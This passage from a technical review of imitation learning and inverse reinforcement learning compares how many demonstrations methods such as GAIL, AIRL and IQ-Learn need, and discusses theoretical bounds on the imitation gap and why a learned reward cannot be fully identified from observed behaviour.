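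Even where its scores were flat, the imitator did not always match the expert. On Ant, it scored about 90 with any amount of expert data, while the recorded run scored 117. Something other than the number of demonstrations limited it. DAC without actions scored 113 on Ant from one run, so a better imitation was possible. LWAIL had the best average mainly because it did reasonably well on all four bodies, whereas most of the other methods did badly on at least one.

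LWAIL's single run contains 1,000 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 random pairs and the million steps of practice. When Yang and colleagues left out the learned representation, the average fell to 74, with the largest drops on Walker and Ant.

A good match also requires the expert and the imitator to have similar bodies. In one test, the recordings came from a HalfCheetah with a torso half the normal length, and LWAIL scored 24 instead of 90. More recordings of the shorter body might not have helped, because the imitator can't move exactly the same way.

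### Human demonstrations

Most of these experts were computer programs, but Orsini and colleagues also used some demonstrations from people. They trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter in adversarial imitation, using 11 demonstrations for each task and keeping every 20th state-action pair. On two tasks, in which a five-fingered robot hand opens a door or hammers a nail, they could compare human demonstrations with those of a trained agent.

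| Design choice | Better with a trained agent's demonstrations | Better with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | AIRL | GAIL's −log(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | states and actions, on most tasks | states only |
| Size of the discriminator | less important | small |
| Discriminator regularization | less important | more important |

Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. Researchers who choose a method's settings using artificial demonstrations may find that it works badly with human ones.

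One reason is that people pause. If the cyclist stops at a junction to think, the recording may contain nineteen steps of waiting and then one of turning, all in what looks like the same state. A policy that copies these proportions will have a 95% chance of waiting at each step. Thinning the data makes this worse, because the step on which she turns has only a one-in-twenty chance of being kept. Her next action may also depend on how long she has already waited, which the recorded state doesn't include.

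The way the recordings were made also caused difficulties, because the human operators could stop when they considered the task complete, whereas the imitator always had to act for 200 steps. Some of the human runs were longer than that. The imitator therefore could not always match the human occupancy measure, however well it learned. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's reward worked better because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite for any mismatch, whereas AIRL's divergence can become infinite if the policy visits a single state that the person never did.

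The benchmark reward also didn't exactly match what the operators were trying to maximize. It was highest when the door was fully open, but an operator might stop slightly earlier. This weakens the test for an observer, because an imitator could outscore the operator while copying the operator's aims less faithfully.

Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to generalize from two tasks, and part of the difference comes from the recording procedure rather than from human behaviour. They also fixed the number of demonstrations at 11. Their results show that human data require different settings, but not how many more demonstrations a learner would need.

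Jung and colleagues studied a simpler kind of imperfection by mixing 25 pairs from an expert with 75 from worse policies. They built on 2IWIL, an existing method that estimates how reliable each pair is before imitating. On Ant, 2IWIL scored 478 by itself and 3,765 with Jung and colleagues' additional training. The same training had reached 4,555 with 100 expert pairs, so the bad data still lowered the score. On HalfCheetah, 2IWIL scored 4,573 by itself and 5,217 with the additional training, compared with 5,416 for that training with 100 expert pairs, which suggests that the size of this drop depends heavily on the task. These mixtures test whether a learner can cope with poor behaviour, but not whether it can cope with hesitation or habits that depend on the past.

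### When more demonstrations help

One demonstration is often less informative than the walking tasks suggest, because a body that runs for 1,000 steps repeats much the same stride, always with the same goal. Garg and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that had to reach a target in a different place in each episode, so each demonstration showed how to reach only one of the possible targets. The expert's average return on this task was about 990.

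| Demonstrations | IQ-Learn offline | IQ-Learn online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |
| 50 | not tested | 926 |

Here every increase in the number of demonstrations helped. With 50, the online learner was still slightly short of the expert, and GAIL scored only 440. If the cyclist stayed with a different friend every night, one recorded ride would show how to reach only one friend's house, and an imitator would need rides to many houses before it could reliably reach a new one. The number of different goals in the recordings can therefore matter more than the number of recordings.

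Varied starting positions cause a similar problem, but practice in the environment can make up for some of the missing demonstrations. In Garg and colleagues' LunarLander test, the online learner still averaged 250 points from a shifted starting position when given ten demonstrations from the usual position.

Practice isn't always enough, however. Yang and colleagues tested LWAIL in two mazes with one demonstration and added random noise to the starting state. In the medium-sized maze, LWAIL scored 145 without noise and 135 at the highest noise level. Without its learned representation, it scored 118 with no noise but −17 at the lower noise level. Both versions could practise in the maze, so the difference came from how well each could relate an unfamiliar starting state to the demonstrated states.

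Missing actions also increased the number of demonstrations that IQ-Learn needed, as its online returns from states alone show.

| Task | 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 452 | 485 |
| LunarLander | 20 | 220 |
| Hopper | 2,507 | 3,465 |

On Hopper, IQ-Learn scored 3,546 with one demonstration that included actions, about 1,000 points more than without them. With ten demonstrations, the difference was only about 60 points. Orsini and colleagues likewise found that, with 11 demonstrations per task, a discriminator given only states did almost as well as one also given actions. LWAIL nearly matched the expert on Hopper using only the states from a single demonstration, so missing actions don't always make more demonstrations necessary. The number needed also depends on what information the learner already has about the environment's dynamics.

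The arm task shows most clearly how much access to the environment helps. The online learner scored 485 with five demonstrations, while the offline learner scored only 325 with 20. Behavioural cloning, which also had no practice, scored 325 with 50. Anyone who claims that one demonstration is enough therefore needs to specify whether the learner could practise and whether it had to handle goals or starting positions that the demonstration didn't show.

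## Why a few trajectories can be enough to copy behaviour

Practice can make up for missing demonstrations because the learner can learn how to get back to states that the demonstrations cover. The Loop MDP, a three-state example from *IQ-Learn*, isolates this effect. Each run starts in s₀ and goes on to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. Each correct action earns a point, and the only demonstration never visits s₂.

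The clone that Garg and colleagues trained averaged only 54 points out of 100, because it had learned the wrong action in s₂ and earned almost nothing on runs that reached that state.

SQIL and the online version of IQ-Learn both scored 100. They started with no more information about s₂ than the clone had, but during practice they learned which action leads from s₂ to s₁, where they could copy the demonstration.

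The task's design also helps. The action that leads back to s₁ must itself earn a point, or no method could score 100. If two actions led back and only one earned the point, the learner could not tell from the demonstration or from practice which one the expert preferred.

A few more demonstrations would also have prevented the clone's failure. Each demonstration has an even chance of visiting s₂, so the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in 32 with five demonstrations and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. Practice therefore gives a large advantage in this task only when demonstrations are very scarce. Theorists have tried to find out how far this holds for whole classes of tasks by proving upper limits on the imitation gap.

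### Two bounds that are useless for one demonstration

The bounds depend on four numbers:

- N, the number of expert trajectories
- H, the number of steps in each trajectory
- |S|, the number of states
- |A|, the number of actions available in each state.

The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, so the imitation gap can't exceed H. The expert is deterministic, and the formulas leave out constant factors.

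For cloning, the bound is

|S|H² / N

Xu and colleagues credit this bound to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. It comes from counting the states that the demonstrations missed. Suppose the cyclist is at a certain junction at step 40 with probability p. The probability that none of the N recordings shows her there at that step is (1 − p)^N. The probability that a new ride reaches the junction at that step and no recording shows what to do there is therefore p(1 − p)^N. For any p, this is at most 1/(eN), or about 0.37/N. Summing over all states gives roughly |S|/N for each step and |S|H/N for the whole ride. Each unfamiliar state can reduce the reward by up to H, which gives the second factor of H.

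The classical bound for adversarial imitation is

H · √(|S||A| / N)

The formula applies to a method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, which matches the expert's feature averages. The argument uses the occupancy measure. Let ε be the distance between the expert's true occupancies and the frequencies in the demonstrations, added up over all steps. The imitator that best matches those frequencies is at least as close to them as the expert is, so the imitator and the expert are at most 2ε apart. With rewards between 0 and 1, the imitation gap is then also at most 2ε. The sampling error ε shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, which explains the square root in the formula.

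With a single demonstration of a task that has 100 states, two actions and 1,000 steps, the cloning formula gives a bound of 100 million and the adversarial formula gives about 14,000. The gap can't exceed 1,000 anyway, so neither bound rules out total failure or explains why adversarial methods often succeed with one trajectory.

### Tasks where a mistake is final

Xu and colleagues looked for a feature of walking tasks that would explain it, and settled on falling over. In their class of tasks, states are either good or bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 and can lead to any good state, while every other action earns 0 and leads to a bad state. Bad states earn nothing, and there is no way out of them. For an adversarial method that measures the total variation distance between occupancies, the gap is then at most

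min( 1, √(|S| / N) )

The horizon has disappeared. With 100 states and one demonstration, the square root is 10, so the limit is 1 point out of 1,000.

| Bound on the gap, with 100 states, 2 actions and 1,000 steps | N = 1 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Classical adversarial bound | 1,000 | 447 | 14 |
| Adversarial bound when mistakes are final | 1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

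A two-step example shows how this works. There are two good states, A and B, and one bad state. A run starts in A or B with equal probability, and the expert's action leads to A or B with equal probability. The learner has two demonstrations, "A, then A" and "A, then B", which don't show what the expert does in B at the first step. A clone that starts in B therefore picks one of the two actions at random. Half of its runs start in B, and it picks the wrong action in half of those, so it loses both points in a quarter of all runs and its imitation gap is 0.5.

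The adversarial method compares frequencies at both steps. At the first step, its choice in B doesn't affect the distance, because the demonstrations contain neither action there. The choice does affect the distance at the second step. If β is the probability of taking the expert's action in B, the policy reaches the bad state with probability 0.5(1 − β), and the expert never does. The total distance is 2 − β, which is smallest when β = 1. The method therefore finds the right action in a state it has no data on, and its gap is zero.

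For longer runs, the proof works backwards from the end and rules out mistakes at every step except the last, which has no later step to expose them. The loss is therefore at most one point, however long the run is.

Xu and colleagues checked this on a task with 19 good states and one bad one, and ran the same comparison on Hopper. Each learner had one demonstration, and the table gives the imitation gaps.

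| Steps in a run | Cloning, 20 states | Adversarial, 20 states | Cloning, Hopper | Adversarial, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.9 | 0.69 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 498.9 | 0.70 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 998.9 | 0.71 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 1,998.9 | 0.71 | 6,241 | −32 |

In the 20-state task with 1,000 steps, the frequencies in the demonstration differed from the expert's true occupancies by 1,895, out of a possible 2,000. The adversarial learner still lost less than one point. The classical argument fails here because it rests on the assumption that an imitator can be no better than its estimate of the expert's occupancies.

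Hopper doesn't strictly belong to this class, since a slightly wrong movement doesn't necessarily end in a fall. On runs of 100 steps, cloning did about as well as the adversarial method, presumably because errors had little time to build up. The theorem is a plausible explanation of the walking results, but it doesn't prove that a real robot needs only one trajectory.

The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the dynamics and finds the best possible match, so it doesn't account for how much practice the learner needs. Xu and colleagues extend it to imperfect matches. The extra loss is proportional to the optimization error divided by c, the smallest probability of getting from one good state to another at a later step when the first action is the expert's. In the 20-state task, this ratio stayed near 0.43 as the horizon grew from 100 to 2,000 steps, so the extra loss didn't grow much.

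### Tasks where later states reveal nothing

The gap grows with H again when actions don't affect which state the agent reaches. In the second class that Xu and colleagues describe, every action leaves the agent in the same state, and only the expert's action earns a point. For example, a cyclist on an exercise bike might only need to use the right gear. A wrong gear doesn't move her anywhere, so the mistake can't be detected from later states. A task of H steps is therefore H separate problems, and their errors add up.

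Adversarial methods can even go wrong in states they have seen. Suppose she gets the gym's red bike or its blue one with probability 0.5 each. Ten recordings happen to show four sessions on the red bike and six on the blue, always in the right gear. An imitator that always uses the right gear has an occupancy of 0.5 on each bike, while the recorded occupancies are 0.4 and 0.6, so the distance between them is 0.2 at each step.

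Another imitator uses the wrong gear on the red bike a fifth of the time. It matches the recorded 0.4 for the right gear on that bike, but adds 0.1 for the wrong gear and falls 0.1 short on the blue bike. Its distance is also 0.2, so the method ranks the two imitators equally, although the second loses 100 points over 1,000 steps. An entropy bonus would make this worse by favouring the second, which is more random. A clone would lose nothing, because the demonstrations show the right gear on both bikes.

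Xu and colleagues prove that if the method chooses at random among equally good matches, its worst-case gap in this class is on the order of H√(|S|/N), capped at H. With 100 states and 1,000 steps, reducing this gap to 100 points takes about 10,000 demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues expect such isolated states to be rare in practice, but ordinary tasks can contain something similar. In the arm task, where IQ-Learn kept improving up to 50 demonstrations, no action moves the target. An agent practising with the target in one place therefore can't reach the states in a demonstration where the target is elsewhere, which may be partly why one demonstration was not enough.

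### Cloning without the squared horizon

The cloning bound of |S|H²/N assumes that the clone learns a separate rule for each time step. In practice, a network uses the same weights throughout the run. Foster and colleagues show that with the logarithmic loss and a deterministic expert, the clone's gap is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the clone chooses from, which must include the expert's.

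The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. If the clone agrees with the expert throughout a run, it loses nothing, and if it departs at any point, it loses at most R, so the gap is at most R times the probability of at least one departure. Until the first departure, the clone visits exactly the states that the expert would visit. The probability of a departure is therefore the same on the clone's runs as on the expert's, and how badly the clone behaves after a mistake does not affect the bound.

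The log loss suits this argument because the log-probabilities of the actions add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of choices, so minimizing the loss fits whole trajectories. A loss that counts wrong actions step by step doesn't have this property, and its guarantee is worse by a factor of H.

With 100 states, two actions and one rule for all time steps, there are 2^100 policies. For δ = 0.05, the bound is then 584R/N, so it becomes informative after 584 trajectories and guarantees a gap below 10% of R after 5,840. Under the older bound, the same results take 100,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories, even without its constant factors. The new bound gives reason to doubt that imitation always needs interaction, but for a single trajectory it is 584 times the largest possible loss, so it doesn't explain success in that case.

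It also matches the best rate possible in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states and two actions where every method, even one that knows the dynamics and can ask the expert what it would do, has an expected gap of at least order H/N. In the class where mistakes are final, one trajectory keeps the adversarial gap at about 1, so this task can't belong to that class.

The assumption that the clone can represent the expert's policy matters too. If the best policy it can represent still errs at a rate ε per step, the loss can again grow to RHε, which is quadratic in H when R equals H. Longer tasks can also require more complicated policies. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, a network had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The clone's shortfall grew with the length of the sequence, which did not happen in the walking and Atari tests. A measure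 of the expert network's complexity grew too.

Foster and colleagues also construct an example in which questioning the expert helps. The expert's first move is very complicated, but correcting a bad first move is simple. Behaviour cloning needs many trajectories to learn the first move, whereas DAgger can skip it and learn the correction from a few questions.

In another example, the expert never visits a certain state, but its choice there would reveal which policy it follows. A learner that deliberately visits that state and queries the expert needs only a few episodes. DAgger gains nothing from the state because it doesn't search for informative states. Similarly, the best street to ask the cyclist about might be one she never uses. These advantages require answers from the expert, which a simulator can't supply.

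### Experts who randomize

One observation shows what a deterministic expert does in a state, but estimating how often a stochastic expert takes each action requires many. If a cyclist takes the river path on 90% of evenings, an imitator's estimate from 100 evenings will typically be off by three percentage points. Halving that error requires four times as many evenings.

Foster and colleagues' bound for a randomizing expert contains the same square root. Apart from constant factors, it is

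√( σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / N ) + R · log N · log(|Π|/δ) / N

The variance σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. It is the average squared difference, at each step, between the value of the chosen action and the average value of the expert's choices, summed over the run.

If the cyclist tosses a coin between two equally good routes, the toss adds nothing to σ², and the gap still shrinks at the fast 1/N rate, apart from the factor log N. If one route is much worse for her, the first term soon dominates and the gap shrinks only as 1/√N. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this slower rate in general, even by questioning the expert.

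In a task of 1,000 steps worth up to 1 point each, σ can be as large as 500 if the expert tosses a coin at the first step to decide whether to earn every point or none. If no single action can change the expected return by more than 1 point, σ is at most about 32, because σ² then can't exceed the number of steps. An expert whose random choices each have little effect on the return is therefore much easier to copy than one who occasionally risks the whole return on a single random choice.

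### Penalties on reward and policy

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved a 1/N rate for adversarial imitation that doesn't require a deterministic expert. Their algorithm plays one episode per round. Before each episode, it plans a policy for the current reward, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and a penalty of strength τ for departing from a reference policy. After the episode, it updates the reward to separate the expert's steps from the policy's, with a penalty of strength α on the squared reward. After K episodes and N demonstrations, their bound is of the order of

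1/K + 1/N

when the penalties stay fixed, apart from logarithmic factors and terms for the horizon and the complexity of the functions.

The speed comes from the curvature that the penalties add. Suppose the advantage of setting a reward to r is g·r, where r must lie between −1 and 1 and the learner estimates g from data. Without a penalty, the best choice is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of g. If the estimate is off by 0.1, the learner can choose the wrong end and lose up to 0.2. With a penalty of r²/2, the best choice is r = g, and the loss from the same error is only 0.005. A hundred times as much data cuts the estimation error to 0.01, which reduces the loss by a factor of 10 without the penalty and 100 with it.

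However, this bound applies to a regularized gap, not the ordinary imitation gap. The regularized gap is based on a score that compares the expert's return with the policy's under the learned reward and includes both penalties. It equals how much the score would rise if the reward switched to its best response, plus how much the score would fall if the policy switched to its own best response.

A regularized gap of zero doesn't guarantee a perfect copy. When the cyclist took the river path on nine evenings out of ten, IQ-Learn's exact solution with α = 1 took it only 83% of the time. That solution's regularized gap is zero under IQ-Learn's own objective, but its ordinary gap is 0.07 if the river path is really worth 1 and the main street 0.

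Weaker penalties reduce this distortion but also weaken the guarantee, because part of Zhou and colleagues' bound grows as 1/(αN) when α is small. If the distortion shrinks in proportion to α, the best compromise is an α of about 1/√N, which brings back the slow rate. Zhou and colleagues note that their result doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' lower bound for randomizing experts, because the two concern different quantities. The planning term in the practice requirement also grows as H⁵, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 steps, so the theorem is better evidence about rates than about how many episodes a real learner needs.

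### Starting with a reward as well as a policy

Xu, Chen and colleagues do bound the ordinary imitation gap in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (June 2026). They ask why starting adversarial training from a cloned policy helps so little. In several earlier experiments, the clone's performance fell soon after adversarial training began, and most of the head start disappeared.

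Their bound for this procedure has a policy error, a reward error, a term for the limited number of demonstrations, and a smaller term for the size of the policy updates. Cloning reduces the policy error. The reward error compares how far the first policy falls short of the expert under the true reward with how far it falls short under the first learned reward. That learned reward starts out random, so this error can be large, and a good policy may then train on a signal unrelated to the task.

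The bound divides the reward error by the number of training rounds, K, so the error adds less to the bound as training goes on. In a run of 1,000 steps, the error can reach 2,000, which adds 20 points to the bound after 100 rounds but only 0.2 after 10,000.

The remedy, CoPT-AIL, uses one round of cloning to initialise both the policy and the reward. If the expert follows the soft model, the logarithm of its policy equals the true reward plus potential shaping, as in CSIL. Shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so it cancels when the method compares two policies. The clone's log-probabilities can therefore serve as the first reward, without the method ever having to find the true one. Xu and colleagues prove that this gives a better bound on the ordinary gap than standard adversarial imitation under what they call mild assumptions, and report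 that it outperformed existing methods in their experiments.

The benefit is mainly a saving in practice. In their bound for policy pretraining alone, the demonstration term is

2 · √( 2|S||A|H² · log(H/δ) / N )

which doesn't contain K, so more rounds can't reduce it. For the task with 100 states, two actions and 1,000 steps, with δ = 0.05, it is about 126,000 with one demonstration. It falls below the maximum loss of 1,000 only after roughly 16,000 demonstrations. And a clone trained on one ride gives a starting reward that is unreliable wherever the ride didn't go.

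### The same guarantee for every reward

The proofs for the ordinary gap bound the lost return without identifying what the expert wants. The classical adversarial bound holds for every reward between 0 and 1 per step, and Foster and colleagues' bound holds for every reward whose total is at most R, so neither can help an observer tell whether a cyclist loves the river or fears traffic.

The error in an inferred reward can be large even when the gap is zero. Suppose there is no discounting, and we add 5 points to every step that arrives at the bridge and subtract 5 from every step that leaves it. Every ride from her office to her home keeps the same total, so an imitator trained on the altered reward performs just as well. But an observer who reads the rewards one by one would conclude that she loves reaching the bridge and hates leaving it.

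A small gap also doesn't show how strong the expert's preferences are. In the tasks where mistakes are final, the imitator learns to avoid falling because the expert never falls. Her demonstration, and therefore the imitator, would be the same whether a fall lost her 1 point or 1,000. So an observer can't use the imitator's riding skill to work out how much risk she would accept to get home ten minutes earlier.

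## What the learned reward says about preferences

An observer with unlimited recordings could work out the cyclist's policy exactly, including how often she takes each turning, but infinitely many rewards would still explain it. Adding 5 points for reaching the bridge and subtracting 5 for leaving it produced one such reward, and a short formula gives all the others.

### A known policy and an unknown reward

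If a target never makes mistakes, its behaviour reveals very little about its preferences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward fits any perfect optimizer, because it makes every action optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever the target does in each state and 0 for everything else also fits.

The soft model gives the observer more to work with, because the frequency of each inferior choice shows how much worse it is. Under that model, with rationality β, a reward fits a policy π exactly when

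r(s,a) = (1/β) · log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s')]

for some function V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state, and that it is then the soft value function of the resulting reward. Changing V only adds the same amount to the soft Q-values of all the actions in a state, which leaves the policy unchanged.

In an environment with 100 states and two actions, a reward consists of 200 numbers. The policy provides only 100 independent numbers, because the two action probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves one number per state that more recordings of the same behaviour can't determine.

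Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use "Boltzmann-rational" for a slightly different agent, whose softmax uses ordinary optimal values instead of soft ones. From this agent's policy, an observer can work out how far each action's value falls below that of the best action in the same state, but still can't determine the value of the state itself.

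Setting V to zero and β to 1 gives r = log π. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator, and it fits any observed policy perfectly. If the cyclist takes the river path 73% of the time, it assigns a reward of −0.31 to the river path and −1.31 to the main street. It explains every choice by immediate reward, so a cyclist who turns left to reach a mile of river further on would appear to like left turns. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume the demonstrator is short-sighted in this way.

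### Two doors

Suppose a woman stands in a hall with two doors. She goes through one, spends one step in the room behind it and leaves. The left room is worth 4 to her and the right room is worth 0. The turn itself is worth 0 in either direction. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, turning left has a Q-value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and turning right has 0, so she goes left 97% of the time.

A second woman gets 3.6 from turning left and nothing from either room. Her Q-values are the same as the first woman's, so she also goes left 97% of the time, and we can't tell the two apart however many recordings we have. But if someone swaps the rooms, the first woman will go right 97% of the time, while the second will keep going left.

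Many other rewards fit as well. The table shows examples that vary the worth of the room originally on the left and adjust the reward for turning left to match.

| Worth of that room | Reward for turning left | Chance of going left before the swap | Chance of going left after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 97% | 86% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 97% | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 6 | −1.8 | 97% | less than 0.1% |

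The swap matters because potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies under any dynamics only if the reward can depend on the next state. A reward of 3.6 for turning left would still favour the same door after the swap, even though the first woman's favourite room is now behind the other one. If the 3.6 were instead for entering that room, the reward would move with it.

Skalse and colleagues call the step from one to the other S'-redistribution, which is any change to r(s,a,s') that preserves its average over the next states. A transition that never happens doesn't affect the average, so its reward can be anything. Before the swap, turning left never led to the right room, so the recordings don't limit the reward for that transition.

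This ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the observer's question. Skalse and colleagues compare the rewards that fit the data with the rewards that would lead to the same answer in a particular application. Suppose the left door starts to charge a toll that lowers the woman's reward by 1 unit. In every row of the table, the predicted chance that she goes left is then 93%, because the rooms haven't moved and the gap falls from 3.6 to 2.6. Rawat and Rust describe similar results in economics, where some predictions about a changed policy hold even though the reward isn't fully known.

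Watching the woman after the swap would settle which of the table's rewards is hers. Cao and colleagues prove that recordings from two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. The environments must differ sufficiently because, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the reward stays ambiguous if shaping can produce the same altered reward in both. Adding 1 to the reward for both rooms is such a change. She always enters one of the rooms, so her choices in either arrangement don't show whether she enjoys being in a room at all.

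### The reward that IQ-Learn picks

Garg and colleagues prove that IQ-Learn's objective has a single solution, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the uniqueness comes from the reward regularizer. With a very weak penalty, IQ-Learn learns the compatible reward with the smallest average square over the woman's discounted steps.

In the two-door example, this reward is 0.05 each for turning left and for the left room, and −1.84 each for turning right and for the right room. The squared penalty is smallest when the rewards are spread evenly, so it divides the credit equally between the turn and the room. After the swap, this reward predicts that she will go left 55% of the time. The first woman would go left 3% of the time and the second 97%, so the prediction is far off for both.

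An observer might instead apply the single-transition formula, Q(s,a) − γV(s'), to the new next state. But a planner that uses this reward adds γV(s') back as the value of the next state, which leaves the old Q-value and therefore the old policy, whatever the new dynamics are. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and that this prevents simple transfer to another environment.

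### Correlations with the true reward

Garg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their learned rewards are suitable for IRL, because these have a high Pearson correlation with the true rewards. This correlation is 1 when two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Environment | Correlation of IQ-Learn's reward with the true reward |
|---|---|
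| CartPole | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.67 |

The paper describes the comparison in detail only for Hopper. IQ-Learn had ten demonstrations, and each data point was the total reward for an episode. In similar comparisons, GAIL scored 0.90 and SQIL 0.72.

Episode totals hide the ambiguity that matters most to an observer. In the two-door example, an episode that goes left earns 4 under one reward and 3.6 under the other, and an episode that goes right earns 0 under both. The totals have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the better door after the swap differs between the two rewards. The step-by-step rewards, across the two turns and the two rooms, have a correlation of −0.33.

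Hopper's totals also depend heavily on how long the robot stays upright, so a constant reward for every step would probably correlate well with them too. GAIL's correlation on Hopper was 0.90, even though Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) say in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL does not recover reward functions at all. IQ-Learn's correlation was higher, at 0.99, but a high correlation on this test is weak evidence that a method has inferred preferences.

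CartPole is an extreme case of the same weakness, because its true reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. Correlation with a constant is undefined, so the 0.99 presumably also compares totals, in which case any positive constant reward would have scored 1.

HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so a constant reward would have no advantage there. Its correlation of 0.86 means that a straight-line fit explains about 74% of the variation in the true reward, compared with 45% for Pong. Pong's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that IQ-Learn inferred the wrong goal. The true reward arrives only when a player scores, while a shaped reward could credit the good shots leading up to the point. If the comparison was step by step, this difference would lower the correlation even if both rewards led to the same play.

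None of these tests changed the dynamics. They show that IQ-Learn's reward can often be used to distinguish good episodes from bad ones in the environment where it was learned, which is useful for monitoring an imitator. The correlations don't show what the first woman would do after the swap, which is what her observer needs to know.

### AIRL's attempt to separate reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues tried to learn a reward that would survive a change of dynamics. Their method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), keeps GAIL's alternation between a discriminator and a policy but gives the discriminator a fixed structure:

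D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / ( exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s) )

f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, and the formula uses its probabilities directly. The network g is meant to learn the reward, and the network h is meant to learn the shaping. After training, the observer keeps g and discards h.

When the copy is perfect, D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But in AIRL this means that exp f equals π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's policy instead of a constant. If every action has only one possible outcome and β = 1, the formula for compatible rewards says that

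log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γV(s') − V(s)

Setting g to the true reward and h to its soft value matches this. Other pairs match it just as well, because a change in g can offset any change in h. In the two-door example, g could still assign 3.6 to turning left.

Fu and colleagues therefore restrict g to depend on the state alone. Both turns happen in the hall, so they now have the same reward, and the preference for left can only come from the rooms. The gap of 3.6 requires the left room to be worth 4 more than the right one, which is correct for the first woman.

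The general argument takes three steps. Let d(s) be the difference between h(s) and the true value V(s). Setting f equal to log π gives

g(s) − r(s) = d(s) − γd(s')

The left side doesn't depend on s', so d must be the same for all the states that can follow s. If these sets of successors overlap enough to link all the states, d is constant everywhere. Then g differs from the true reward only by a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result for state-only rewards.

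This result comes mostly from the restriction. For the second woman, AIRL would also assign the left room a reward 4 higher than the right one, and after the swap it would send her through the wrong door. It cannot represent a preference for a turn, so it represents hers as a preference for a room. This reward would fit her recorded behaviour perfectly, so the recordings would not reveal the mistake.

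Garg and colleagues also have a state-only version of IQ-Learn. In a maze where a point had to reach a target, its learned reward was high on all sides of the target. This shows that the reward doesn't depend on the direction of movement, but a picture of the reward can't show whether it would still work in a different maze.

Fu and colleagues tested a change of dynamics. By Rawat and Rust's account, a simulated four-legged ant trained with GAIL failed completely once two of its legs were disabled, whereas AIRL's reward allowed the ant to learn a new crawling gait. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the old behaviour no longer worked. But the task suits AIRL, because a reward for where the ant is or how it moves can depend largely on states, and what a person cares about may not.

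Rawat and Rust object that economic choices rarely meet AIRL's conditions. Prices and effort depend on the action, so a reward that depends only on the state leaves out part of what people weigh up. Random outcomes also make the separation only approximate, because the logarithm of the policy contains the average value of the possible next states, while f contains h for the one state that followed. If a door leads to either of two rooms by chance, f will generally differ between the two outcomes even though log π doesn't.

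Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues found a way to keep action-dependent rewards. After finishing an episode, a reader can continue or stop. They assume that stopping is worth zero, at that moment and afterwards. This assumption fixes the shaping term, and the reward for continuing then follows from how often people continue. They used the result to simulate pricing policies. In the simulations, putting paywalls on the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free kept people reading and raised revenue.

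This kind of assumption is called a normalizing or anchor action. Rawat and Rust warn that it is far from harmless, because the model fits the behaviour perfectly even if the anchor is wrong. If a reader hates stopping at a cliffhanger, her reward for stopping there is negative. A model that sets it to zero would represent her frustration as enjoyment of the next episode.

### Comparing rewards and retraining on them

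A fair comparison of two rewards should ignore differences that can't affect behaviour. One way to do this is to choose a fixed policy, such as picking actions at random, and work out the value V_r(s) of each state under that policy and reward r. The corrected reward is

C(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V_r(s')] − V_r(s)

Shaping a reward with a potential Φ lowers V_r by Φ in every state, and the changes to the reward and to V_r cancel in C. Dividing C by its overall size then removes differences of scale, and the distance between two rewards is the distance between their rescaled versions of C. EPIC and STARC are published measures of this general type. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites STARC as a general framework for quantifying differences between reward functions.

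In the two-door example, both women's rewards give C = 1.8 for turning left, −1.8 for turning right and 0 in either room. The distance between the rewards is zero, which is correct while the rooms stay where they are. After the swap, only the first woman's values for the turns change sign, so the distance reaches its maximum. This kind of distance compares rewards only under the dynamics used to compute it, so a researcher who cares about transfer should also compute it for the new environment.

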